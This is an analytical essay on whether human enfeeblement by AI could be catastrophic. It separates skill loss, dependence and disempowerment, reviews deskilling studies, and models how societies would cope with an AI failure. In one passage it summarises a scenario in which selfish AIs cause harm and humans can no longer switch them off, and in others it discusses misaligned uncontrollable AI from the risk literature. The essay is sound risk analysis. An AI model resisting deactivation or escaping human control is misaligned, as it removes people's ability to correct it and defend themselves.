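# When human enfeeblement by AI would be a catastrophe

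## What do skill loss, dependence and disempowerment mean, and what counts as catastrophe?

Human enfeeblement is the widespread weakening of human abilities through reliance on artificial intelligence (AI). Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, credits the name to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell describes people who let AI systems take over more and more of their work until they no longer know how to keep their civilization running. He compares them to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

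Several surveys of AI risk list enfeeblement alongside AI-made weapons and AI systems that escape control as something that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's chance of a good future. Unlike weapons, weakness doesn't kill people by itself, and people have been handing abilities over to machines and specialists for centuries without ruin. Anyone who calls enfeeblement catastrophic therefore needs to explain how it would lead to catastrophe. Writers on the subject give different explanations, sometimes several in one paragraph. To tell these apart, we need to distinguish what people can do, what they need, and what they have the power to decide.

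### Three conditions that come apart

Skill loss means that people can no longer do, or never learn to do, something that people could do before. Never-skilling is the kind of skill loss in which newcomers fail to acquire a skill because AI does the work they would have learned from. Much skill loss is harmless. For example, a clerk in 1750 could cut a goose feather into a pen. Hardly anyone can now, but this doesn't stop people from writing or reduce their say in public affairs.

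Dependence means that people need AI for some function and would suffer serious harm if it stopped. A person with type 1 diabetes depends on insulin in the same way, and would die without it. But she has not lost any skill that earlier patients had, and she can still vote, change her doctor and complain to her pharmacy, so dependence can exist without skill loss or disempowerment.

Disempowerment means that people lose influence over what happens to them, whatever their skills. Suppose a national government abolishes elections in a town and sends a commissioner to run it. The townspeople lose their vote, even though they can bake, teach and mend roofs as well as before and don't depend on anything new.

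Skill loss, dependence and disempowerment may well occur together with AI, but one does not always lead to another. Losing a skill makes people dependent only if they need what the skill produced. People who keep the skill can still be dependent if they have too little fallback capacity, the share of a function that people could keep going without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists knowledge, resources and organizational capacity as things people would need to operate without AI. For example, any head nurse can write a staff schedule by hand, but a hospital that has left its schedules to software for ten years may be unable to produce four thousand of them at short notice.

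Dependence can turn into disempowerment even if no one takes away a right. An organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, but be unable to do without it because it has no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore asks whether people could take back a delegated task in practice, and gives little weight to a nominal right to do so. Independent fallback systems, human experts who stay in practice and rehearsed changeover procedures make it easier to take a task back. Similarly, the diabetic is protected because several firms make insulin and the law limits what they can demand. If there were only one maker and no such law, that maker would have power over her.

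The link from skill loss to disempowerment is probably the weakest. Shareholders, for example, control steelworks they could not operate. They presumably need some ability to tell good management from bad, but that takes much less skill than running a furnace.

Writers also disagree about what comes first. Russell starts with machines doing the work, which removes the incentive to learn. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) starts with a slow decline of human autonomy and treats the loss of skills as something that may follow. This is closer to the "gradual disempowerment" thesis of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence in small steps. Even catalogs that separate the conditions sometimes mix them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, has one heading for overreliance and another for loss of human agency and autonomy. It 
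lists a concern about skill, that people will do less creative and analytical thinking, under agency, and a concern about power, that an uncontrolled attachment to an AI system could compromise a person's freedom to decide, under overreliance.

### How the main sources define enfeeblement

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define enfeeblement only in terms of ability, as AI systems making people physically or mentally weaker, whether by helping them or by meddling with them. As a safeguard, they propose agreed measures of attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health, so that people would notice a general decline. These measures would detect skill loss, but they would miss dependence in a population that scored as well as ever yet could not feed itself if the software stopped.

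Critch and Krueger are concerned with human extinction, and they sort risks by how many causal steps separate them from it. The risks one step away are events that release an AI technology that is both "prepotent" (it transforms the world and humanity cannot stop it) and misaligned (roughly, humanity would not survive the result). The risks two steps away are "hazardous social conditions" that make such events more likely. Enfeeblement is one of these conditions, along with unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans, and the breakdown of sensible discussion about existential risk from AI.

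Critch and Krueger argue that if individuals and institutions get worse at making decisions, they may mismanage the hazardous technologies that earlier generations left them. Developers would then be more likely to build a prepotent system without coordinating, fail to recognize that it is prepotent or misaligned, or release it against their own wishes. Critch and Krueger do not include deliberate release among these risks, which makes sense if the problem is incompetence. They expect other dangerous technologies to become riskier in the same way.

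On this account, enfeeblement is a risk factor and not itself a catastrophe. But the same passage also calls it "a serious risk to the value of human society as it currently exists", which is a separate concern, because a society could lose much of its value with no change in its chance of extinction. That loss would fall outside the scope of ARCHES. Critch and Krueger leave out "suboptimal futures", in which humans exist but do not flourish to the degree one would hope, because they want to avoid a debate about what makes a future suboptimal and because they think such futures do not naturally belong under the heading "existential". These are reasons for keeping a technical report focused. They do not show that a permanently feeble humanity would be acceptable, and Critch and Krueger do not suggest that it would be.

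ARCHES discusses dependence and disempowerment elsewhere. Critch and Krueger note that switching off a faulty system stops being politically viable once the system is embedded in something like food distribution. Such dependence requires no loss of skill. Under economic displacement, they describe an economy of autonomous corporations that can sustain itself without people, so that humanity loses its bargaining power. People could be disempowered in this way even if they were as clever as anyone alive now.

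Two years later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) merged the three conditions under enfeeblement, one of eight speculative hazards it lists. A single sentence in the main text describes both know-how that erodes as people delegate important functions to machines and a humanity that cannot govern itself and depends completely on machines. The paper compares this to the animated film *WALL-E*, in which idle humans live aboard a ship that robots run. The sentence does not explain why people who could not do the machines' work would also be unable to direct it.

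The appendix to the same work gives a longer version in a different order. In it, AI makes more and more labor faster and cheaper. Organizations hand control to AI systems to keep up, people become economically irrelevant, and displaced workers struggle to get back into automated industries. People lose their reasons to learn only after all this. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the result would be "a morally undesirable world" by objective list theory, the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. They add that humans would have less control of the future.

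The claims joined by "furthermore" need different support. The appeal to objective list theory is about what makes a life go well, and a reader who thinks that only happiness matters can reject it. That reader should still care about losing control, since whoever or whatever takes over might cause misery. Neither claim, as stated, amounts to an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika define an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, but an undesirable world may be temporary, and having less control doesn't mean having none. They do, however, present the hazards as contributors to existential risk and say that they are speculating.

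*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) develops the idea most fully, describing "a gradual slide into dependence" without a coup. In their scenario, society's problems grow more complex and move faster, and people hand functions to AI because it is convenient. The AI systems add to the speed and complexity, until people can cope only by relying on AI still more. AI takes over nearly all intellectual labor and eventually physical labor too. People then have little reason to cultivate skills, lose both their know-how and their understanding of how civilization works, and become wholly dependent. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen even if society provided for everyone out of work. Their conclusion again has two parts, that humanity "is not flourishing" and that it "is no longer in effective control".

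Their short story "Autonomous Economy" follows this decline to disaster. People lose social skills and the ability to cooperate because AI companions never require them to compromise. Dependence grows until nobody could practically reverse it. Some people come to believe that AIs should have rights, so turning some of them off is no longer an option. Meanwhile, competition has favored AIs with selfish traits, and when these start to do harm, humans have almost no way to deactivate them. The AIs' selfishness causes the disaster, while enfeeblement and dependence remove people's defenses against it. If the AIs were benign, the same feeble humans would live on in comfort, and whether that would also be a catastrophe is a separate question.

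More recent definitions still combine skill loss, dependence and disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), defines enfeeblement as the gradual erosion of "human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI systems". This definition makes dependence the cause, so a population that lost its skills without coming to need AI would not count as enfeebled. The chapter adds that, past some threshold, society may have dismantled so much of what it would need to function without AI that going back is practically impossible, even for people who can see the danger. It covers loss of purpose separately, as an "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a life's purpose.

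Rousse, by contrast, equates enfeeblement with something close to that loss of purpose. Rousse thinks that Russell's emphasis on knowledge and autonomy misses the capacity most at risk, the capacity to care. Caring here means finding that something matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees and pursuing it with other people. Rousse treats these as skills that people must practice to keep, so losing them is still skill loss. But the harm can occur without a breakdown or a takeover, because people "to whom nothing really matters" have already suffered it.

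### Where the bar for catastrophe stands

The Future of Humanity Institute's page on *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, loosely defines a global catastrophe as one that causes serious damage on a global scale. Ten million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage would qualify, even if some region escaped unharmed, but ten thousand deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would not. The institute sees no need to set an exact threshold between the two. Grey and Segerie set the level much higher, at about a tenth of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people, though they count everyone affected and not only the dead. They also require that humanity could eventually recover, since otherwise the catastrophe is existential.

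In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) draws the same boundary according to how widely a harm spreads and whether its victims can recover. People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope, even if it is immense, while a terminal harm annihilates or irreversibly cripples them. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable, and so would a worldwide dark age if it passed. But permanent enslavement is terminal for the people who suffer it, so disempowerment can meet the standard even if everyone survives.

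Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, keeps both halves of the definition and distinguishes four classes. Humanity may go extinct early. It may stagnate for good, for example after a collapse it never recovers from. It may reach technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Or it may reach maturity in good shape and ruin its prospects afterward. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, has a simpler scheme of three: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but stays "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". All three fit Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes.

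Requiring a catastrophe to be permanent greatly changes what people are estimating. The cosmologist Martin Rees put the chance of a collapse of civilization this century at one in two, while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Ord told Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, that the two figures measure different things, because after the kind of collapse Rees has in mind "things might pick up".

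It is also hard to show that enfeeblement would be permanent. Every child starts without skills, so a population could in principle relearn in a generation or two what its grandparents gave up, provided that records or teachers survive and somebody wants to learn. Bostrom similarly argues that we should expect a ruined civilization to rebuild eventually, so a plausible case for permanent collapse must explain why it would not. Anyone who claims that enfeeblement is existential must likewise explain why people would not relearn the lost skills.

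Defining existential catastrophe by a loss of expected value, meaning value weighted by its probability, would relax this demand a little. The philosopher Greaves leans toward this definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Greaves observes that if an event counts only when it destroys a large fraction of the future's value, nobody who lived through a totalitarian takeover could be sure that it qualified, because the regime might be short-lived. On the expected-value definition, enfeeblement could be an existential catastrophe even while recovery was still possible, if it made a good future far less likely. Critch and Krueger's line between a risk factor and a catastrophe would then be a matter of degree.

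Greaves also gives a reason not to limit the definition to extinction. Analysts worry about a permanent world dictatorship, or about survivors of a nuclear war who never regain advanced technology, because these outcomes would be similarly bad, so a useful definition has to cover them. Critch and Krueger object that such cases are not obviously about existence. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection but concludes that the concept ideally needs a different name. This seems right, because a definition limited to extinction would treat human weakness only as a possible cause of catastrophe and exclude the possibility that the weakness itself is the catastrophe.

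Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be *Homo sapiens*. If AI systems could have good lives, a future in which they thrived while humans idled might not be an existential catastrophe in his sense. Writers on enfeeblement mostly assume that the lives at stake are human.

### Four arguments

The passages on enfeeblement contain four arguments, and they do not all claim the same kind of catastrophe.

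- The fragility argument is that dependence on AI plus a failure of AI leads to collapse, which would be a global catastrophe, and an existential one only if civilization never recovered.
- The lock-in argument is that people who have lost competence cannot correct a wrong course, so that it lasts, and the result is a lasting bad state, or extinction if the mistake is as deadly as the ones Critch and Krueger have in mind.
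- The takeover argument is that weakened people cannot resist AI systems or human groups that seize control, which could end in extinction or in a lasting bad state under whoever won.
- The intrinsic-loss argument is that losing human abilities and self-direction is bad in itself, even if nothing else goes wrong, so that the catastrophe is a lasting bad state in which people may be safe, well fed and content.

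## How much skill do people lose when AI does the work?

All four arguments draw on skill loss, which is also the easiest part of them to test. Researchers can let people work with AI, then take it away and measure what they can still do. Several teams have done this with doctors, school students, programmers and online volunteers. They have mostly found that people who let AI do a task learn less from the task. The evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already have is much weaker, and some people seem to have become better at their work by using AI.

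### Three ways a skill can disappear

People get worse at things they stop doing, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls deskilling. It happened with ordinary software long before chatbots. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

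In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of decay matters more than it may seem to. When engineers automate the routine work of running a chemical plant, for example, they keep a human operator to watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, since the faults that defeat an automatic system tend to be rare and strange. But the operator has spent months or years watching, so she is out of practice when she has to take over. More reliable automation makes this worse by giving her even less practice. Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of automated plants had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have.

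Those successors are an example of never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues, writing about medical training, describe a second-year resident who hands in a flawless AI-written note but struggles to explain its reasoning. They also describe a variant, "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up something false and mistakes it for competence. In one experiment they cite, medical students who read misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who read no explanation. Never-skilling is probably a more serious problem for a society than skills fading from disuse, because people can only brush up on a skill they once learned.

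The last mechanism is losing the motive to learn. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, and says "it's all because you have to". Society would have broken down if each generation had not learned. Russell thinks our culture of rewarding learning with grades, honors and Nobel prizes exists mostly because competence has been useful. If AI makes competence unnecessary, he thinks that culture might decay very rapidly unless people take steps to maintain it.

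The incentive to train can fall before AI is able to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for cuts in training made because people expect AI to make it worthless. A surgeon needs more than a decade of education, so a student who chooses surgery today has to guess what machines will be able to do in the late 2030s. If enough students and hospitals expect AI to do the work and it can't, there will be a shortage of surgeons that nobody can fix quickly.

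Researchers can run experiments to measure the skills people lose or never learn when AI does the work, but they mostly can't measure the effect of weaker incentives to learn, because no experimenter can take away a person's reasons for having a career.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that skills decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. This skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this detection rate at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Once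 the centers had the software, they used it on some days and not on others, and the main comparison covers only examinations without it. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterward.

That is a drop of about a fifth, which is a lot for experts to lose in three months. However, the cause is hard to determine because there was no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male, and when Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, the centers took in many more people from their waiting lists. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had on record. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,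 points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which can affect detection considerably.

Another of the study's figures makes the drop harder to interpret. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but randomized trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so we would expect a clear improvement. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less careful whether or not the software was running.

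Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They were still using the software on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this made them less motivated and focused on days without it. Similarly, a driver whose own car beeps at obstacles may neglect to look over her shoulder in a rental car, but she still knows how to look. The study shows that these 19 doctors found adenomas in fewer unaided examinations after AI arrived, but not that AI was the reason or that the change would last if the software went away.

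Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether such a change lasts. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mainly because the three who had found the fewest polyps did few examinations in the last phase. The rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

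Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither lost nor gained skill. Their estimates are precise enough to make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least if polyps of that size are a fair stand-in for adenomas. But the experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had, on average, been in the trial for well over a year before the last phase. That much practice ought to improve a trainee, so if they only stayed level, something may have held them back.

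To explain the difference from Poland, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may occur only while doctors are still using the software and fade once they stop. A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation very well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) covers three years at a hospital that had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study included 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In the rooms without the software, doctors who started with good detection rates kept improving, and the weaker ones stayed level. Like the Polish doctors, they worked both with and without AI over the same period, but their unaided work did not get worse.

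An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cautions that the study covered a single hospital and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the software. The doctors might also have improved faster if they had never had the software. Still, the evidence that experienced doctors lose skill currently comes from one before-and-after comparison, and two longer studies did not find the same decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists only the Polish study as direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills. Clinicians are more worried than this evidence justifies. In a US survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

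### Learners who skip the practice

The evidence is stronger for people who have not yet learned a skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practiced math with an unrestricted chatbot that gave them answers, some with a tutoring version that pushed them to work on the problem, and some without AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the unrestricted chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. The students then took an exam on their own. Those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without AI.

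The school could therefore tell almost nothing from the practice scores about what the students had learned. Employers have the same problem, because they see the finished product and rarely test what an employee could do alone.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Lenharo. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because a person who supervises AI-written code mainly needs to notice when it is wrong. The AI group was not significantly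 faster either, since some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Most of these participants had been coding for seven years or more, so never-skilling can also affect experienced people when they need to learn something new. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found large differences in how participants used the assistant, which the average does not show.

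| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
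| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who kept thinking while they used AI scored about as well as people without it, and some took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked follow-up questions about the code may have scored better because they were keener learners than those who pasted it in.

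The same doubt applies to a larger set of experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 354 online volunteers worked on fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. This group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), even though there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence.

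Part of that gap came from how Liu and colleagues selected people for the analysis. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the AI group, presumably because people who were bad at fractions could get the answers from GPT-5. In a second experiment, with 667 volunteers, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse once the AI was gone.

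In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they went on to solve 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Some of this difference is probably because the people who asked for hints were already more able or diligent. People who had AI available but never used it solved 89%, far more than the group without AI, although both had done the same work unaided. Those who never used it must therefore have been more able or diligent to begin with, even though the groups had performed similarly on the easy problems beforehand.

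Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The volunteers who worked alone had just practiced on a dozen similar problems, and most of the AI group had practiced less, so Liu and colleagues mainly measured missed practice and a drop in effort. Finding out whether such effects add up requires following people for longer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) does this with the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern in their practice that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had been on teams for the main international student contests. Among those who reached the university contest after AI tools had arrived, the people whose practice shifted most toward the pattern tended to do better in competition, where AI is forbidden.

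The paper's explanation is that the contests select for real skill, so people who use AI to practice better qualify and people who use it to avoid practice don't. The evidence is correlational, and the records show only signs of AI use. But the explanation would also fit medicine or aviation, where trainees have to pass an unaided test before they can work.

Tests that bar AI need enforcing. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a sterner warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens to get a clean comparison.

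### People who kept or gained skill

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found more encouraging results among 5,172 customer support agents, whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. According to Tsipursky, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and newer and weaker agents gained the most. During occasional outages, agents who had been using the assistant kept some of their improvement. The less experienced of them had also started to communicate more like the company's best agents.

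The outages were not a planned test of memory, and all the agents worked for one firm, but the result shows that people can learn from AI while using it for work. Tsipursky guesses that the result differs from the math experiment because a support agent reads the suggestion, often changes it, and sees how the customer reacts. A student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two tasks differ in other ways. For instance, a good phrase for calming an angry customer is useful again the next day, while the answer to one math problem doesn't help with the next.

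Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background used AI to do data science. The consultants could do the work only while they had the AI, and Wiles and colleagues compare the effect to wearing an exoskeleton. The consultants didn't lose any skill, because they couldn't do data science before. Their reliance on the AI would become a problem if their firm stopped hiring data scientists because the consultants seemed to be managing.

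Another study of consultants measured misplaced trust in AI, which people often confuse with skill loss. The researchers gave 758 consultants realistic business tasks, including one chosen because the AI would get it wrong. On that task, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. They trusted a bad answer that they might have avoided working alone, but as Tsipursky points out, they had not lost any professional knowledge.

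The clearest gain in skill is in the board game Go, which AI programs have played better than any human since about 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to rate professional players' moves over several decades. The players' decisions improved after AI overtook them, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. Go is also a problem for Russell's argument about incentives, because people still spend their childhoods learning the game even though human players are no longer needed to find good moves.

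However, Go professionals have reasons to maintain their skill that most workers lack. They study with AI but must play without it, and their prize money and reputation depend on how they play alone. People also enjoy watching them. None of this is true of someone who maintains a sewage plant. Russell can accept that people will keep up the skills they find enjoyable or impressive and still worry about the others.

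The math tutor results suggest that design can make some difference. Russell says that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. Bastani and colleagues' tutor did a mild version of this and avoided the harm, though its students learned no more than they would have without AI. Liu and colleagues also want AI systems to support people's long-term competence as well as give immediate answers. But a student who wants the answer can usually open another chatbot, so such designs work only where the student wants to learn or someone else controls which tools are available.

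### From one task to a whole society

The four arguments depend on a much larger loss than any of these researchers have measured. Their premise is that many of the tasks that keep a society going are ones almost nobody can do at all. The "17% worse" result compares students who had the unrestricted chatbot with other students, so it doesn't mean that they knew less math than before they started. The programmers with AI could answer half of the quiz on a library that had been new to them an hour earlier. Both groups seem to have learned more slowly, and a society could make up for slower learning with extra practice.

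Getting there would require training to fail for about a generation. Suppose that careers in some profession last 40 years, that its members are spread evenly over those years, and that from tomorrow no newcomer learns the work properly. After ten years, three quarters of today's experts would still be working. After 20 years half would be, and the last would retire after 40. Its members could notice the problem and change course at any point, though this would get harder as the people who could teach retired. The loss would be faster if existing experts also lost skill, but that alone wouldn't be enough as long as new people kept learning.

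Training is more likely to fail for so long if people lose the incentive to learn than if they merely take shortcuts. Schools and licensing boards can counter shortcuts by testing people without AI and failing those who can't do the work, and the Codeforces data suggest that this kind of selection can succeed. Falling incentives are harder to counter, because then fewer people apply, employers stop paying for apprenticeships, and eventually nobody funds the exam. They are the most plausible way for a whole society to lose a skill, but there is also the least evidence for or against them. The experiments barely test them, since Liu and colleagues paid their volunteers to do fractions, and Bastani and colleagues' students had to be in class anyway.

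This loss would also be easy to miss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap", meaning that current data on AI use show how people apply the skills they already have but very little about whether newcomers are acquiring them. Controlled experiments do measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. In the imaginary profession above, the usual productivity statistics could show output rising every year for two decades while old experts checked the AI's work and newcomers passed it on unread.

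AI researchers have mostly not studied deskilling, the loss of skill when AI does the work. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking and mental health, none of which dealt with deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and much of the relevant work appears in medical and education journals. Chalkidis and Søgaard also went through AI companies' technical documents and found far less about deskilling and addiction than about hate speech or weapons.

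The experiments may also understate future skill loss. Most of them tested chatbots, which require a person to at least describe the problem. Shen and Tamkin found that participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions, which may have taught them something. The researchers expect greater loss with agents, systems that carry out a whole task from a short request, because they remove even that effort. No comparable trial has yet studied people who learned a trade mainly by supervising agents.

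One fairly cheap way to find out how much skill people lose would be to give each year's new doctors, engineers and programmers the same test without AI and compare the scores over time.

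## Could dependence on AI and a failure of AI together bring society down?

In the novelist Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room, and a worldwide Machine supplies them with air, light, food and conversation. They press a button for a bath or a bed. When the authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the surface, only a few lecturers complain. Workers still follow the instructions that the Machine's designers left, but each worker has mastered only a part of it, and in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

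The Machine starts to break down, though it is not hostile to anyone. The music develops a fault, the bath water begins to stink, and one day the beds fail to appear anywhere on Earth. People complain to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine, and the committee eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. Then all communication stops at once, the air and light fail, and people die by the hundreds in the tunnels outside their rooms.

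The story contains the whole of the fragility argument, which has five premises:

- **F1:** Vital functions, such as supplying food, water, power and medical care, need AI.
- **F2:** The AI fails across many of these functions at once.
- **F3:** The failure outlasts people's stocks and their efforts at repair.
- **F4:** People cannot do the work themselves in time.
- **F5:** Civilization never recovers from the collapse.

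The first four are enough for a global catastrophe, since a breakdown of the food supply in one large country could kill more than ten million people. An existential catastrophe also requires F5. Whether people could rebuild is a large question of its own, which Forster leaves open. Some exiles survive on the surface, and a dying man is sure that humanity has learned its lesson, while his mother expects some fool to start the Machine again.

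In the story, people can do nothing for themselves and the Machine never works again. Real societies would have some stored supplies and some ability to cope without AI, so whether they collapse depends on how much of each they have and how long the failure lasts.

### How long people could hold out

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that AI runs a country's food distribution and then fails. Warehouses, shops and kitchens hold 7 days of normal supply, and people can get by on 60% of the normal flow. Without AI, workers can still move some share of the food by hand, which is the country's fallback capacity. Stocks have to cover the gap between what people need and what workers can move, so:

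days until stocks run out = stocks ÷ (minimum need − fallback capacity)

In a country with a fallback capacity of 50%, stocks last 7 ÷ (0.6 − 0.5) = 70 days, while in one with 10% they last 7 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 14 days. The first country can survive a 30-day failure, but the second runs out of food 16 days before it ends. A country with a fallback capacity of 60% or more could hold out indefinitely.

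This assumes that people start working by hand on the first day. Suppose instead that they need ten days to find enough drivers, print the delivery lists and agree on who is in charge, and that no food moves until then. By then they have used six of the seven days of supply. Even with a fallback capacity of 50% from then on, the remaining food runs out on day 20. To last the full 30 days, they would have to start deliveries by day 8. This is why F4 includes the words "in time".

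| Stocks (days of normal supply) | Fallback capacity | Manual work starts | Stocks last | Survives a 30-day failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | At once | 70 days | Yes |
| 7 | 50% | After 10 days | 20 days | No |
| 7 | 10% | At once | 14 days | No |
| 20 | 10% | At once | 40 days | Yes |

The formula understates the danger to real societies in at least two ways. First, some services, such as ambulance dispatching, can't be stored, so people have to cover the minimum need from the first minute. Second, vital functions depend on each other. If trucks deliver food and the fuel system can run at only 10% without AI, having enough drivers and paper maps to run the food company at 50% doesn't help much.

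It may be too harsh in another way, because people improvise. They can share food, eat what they would normally throw away and, within a few weeks, teach each other simple jobs. Fallback capacity would probably rise during a long failure, unless the first weeks had already done too much damage.

### Skilled people can still be unable to take over

F4 can be true even if nobody has lost any skill. If a food company has cut its 1,000 delivery planners to 50, those 50 can do only about 5% of the work by hand, however good they are. If the company kept all its planners but threw away the radios, the paper forms and the list of farmers' phone numbers, the planners would still know how to do the work but would lack the tools to do it.

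A capable population could also collapse just because it had cut staff and scrapped old equipment, although writers often present the fragility argument as one about enfeeblement.

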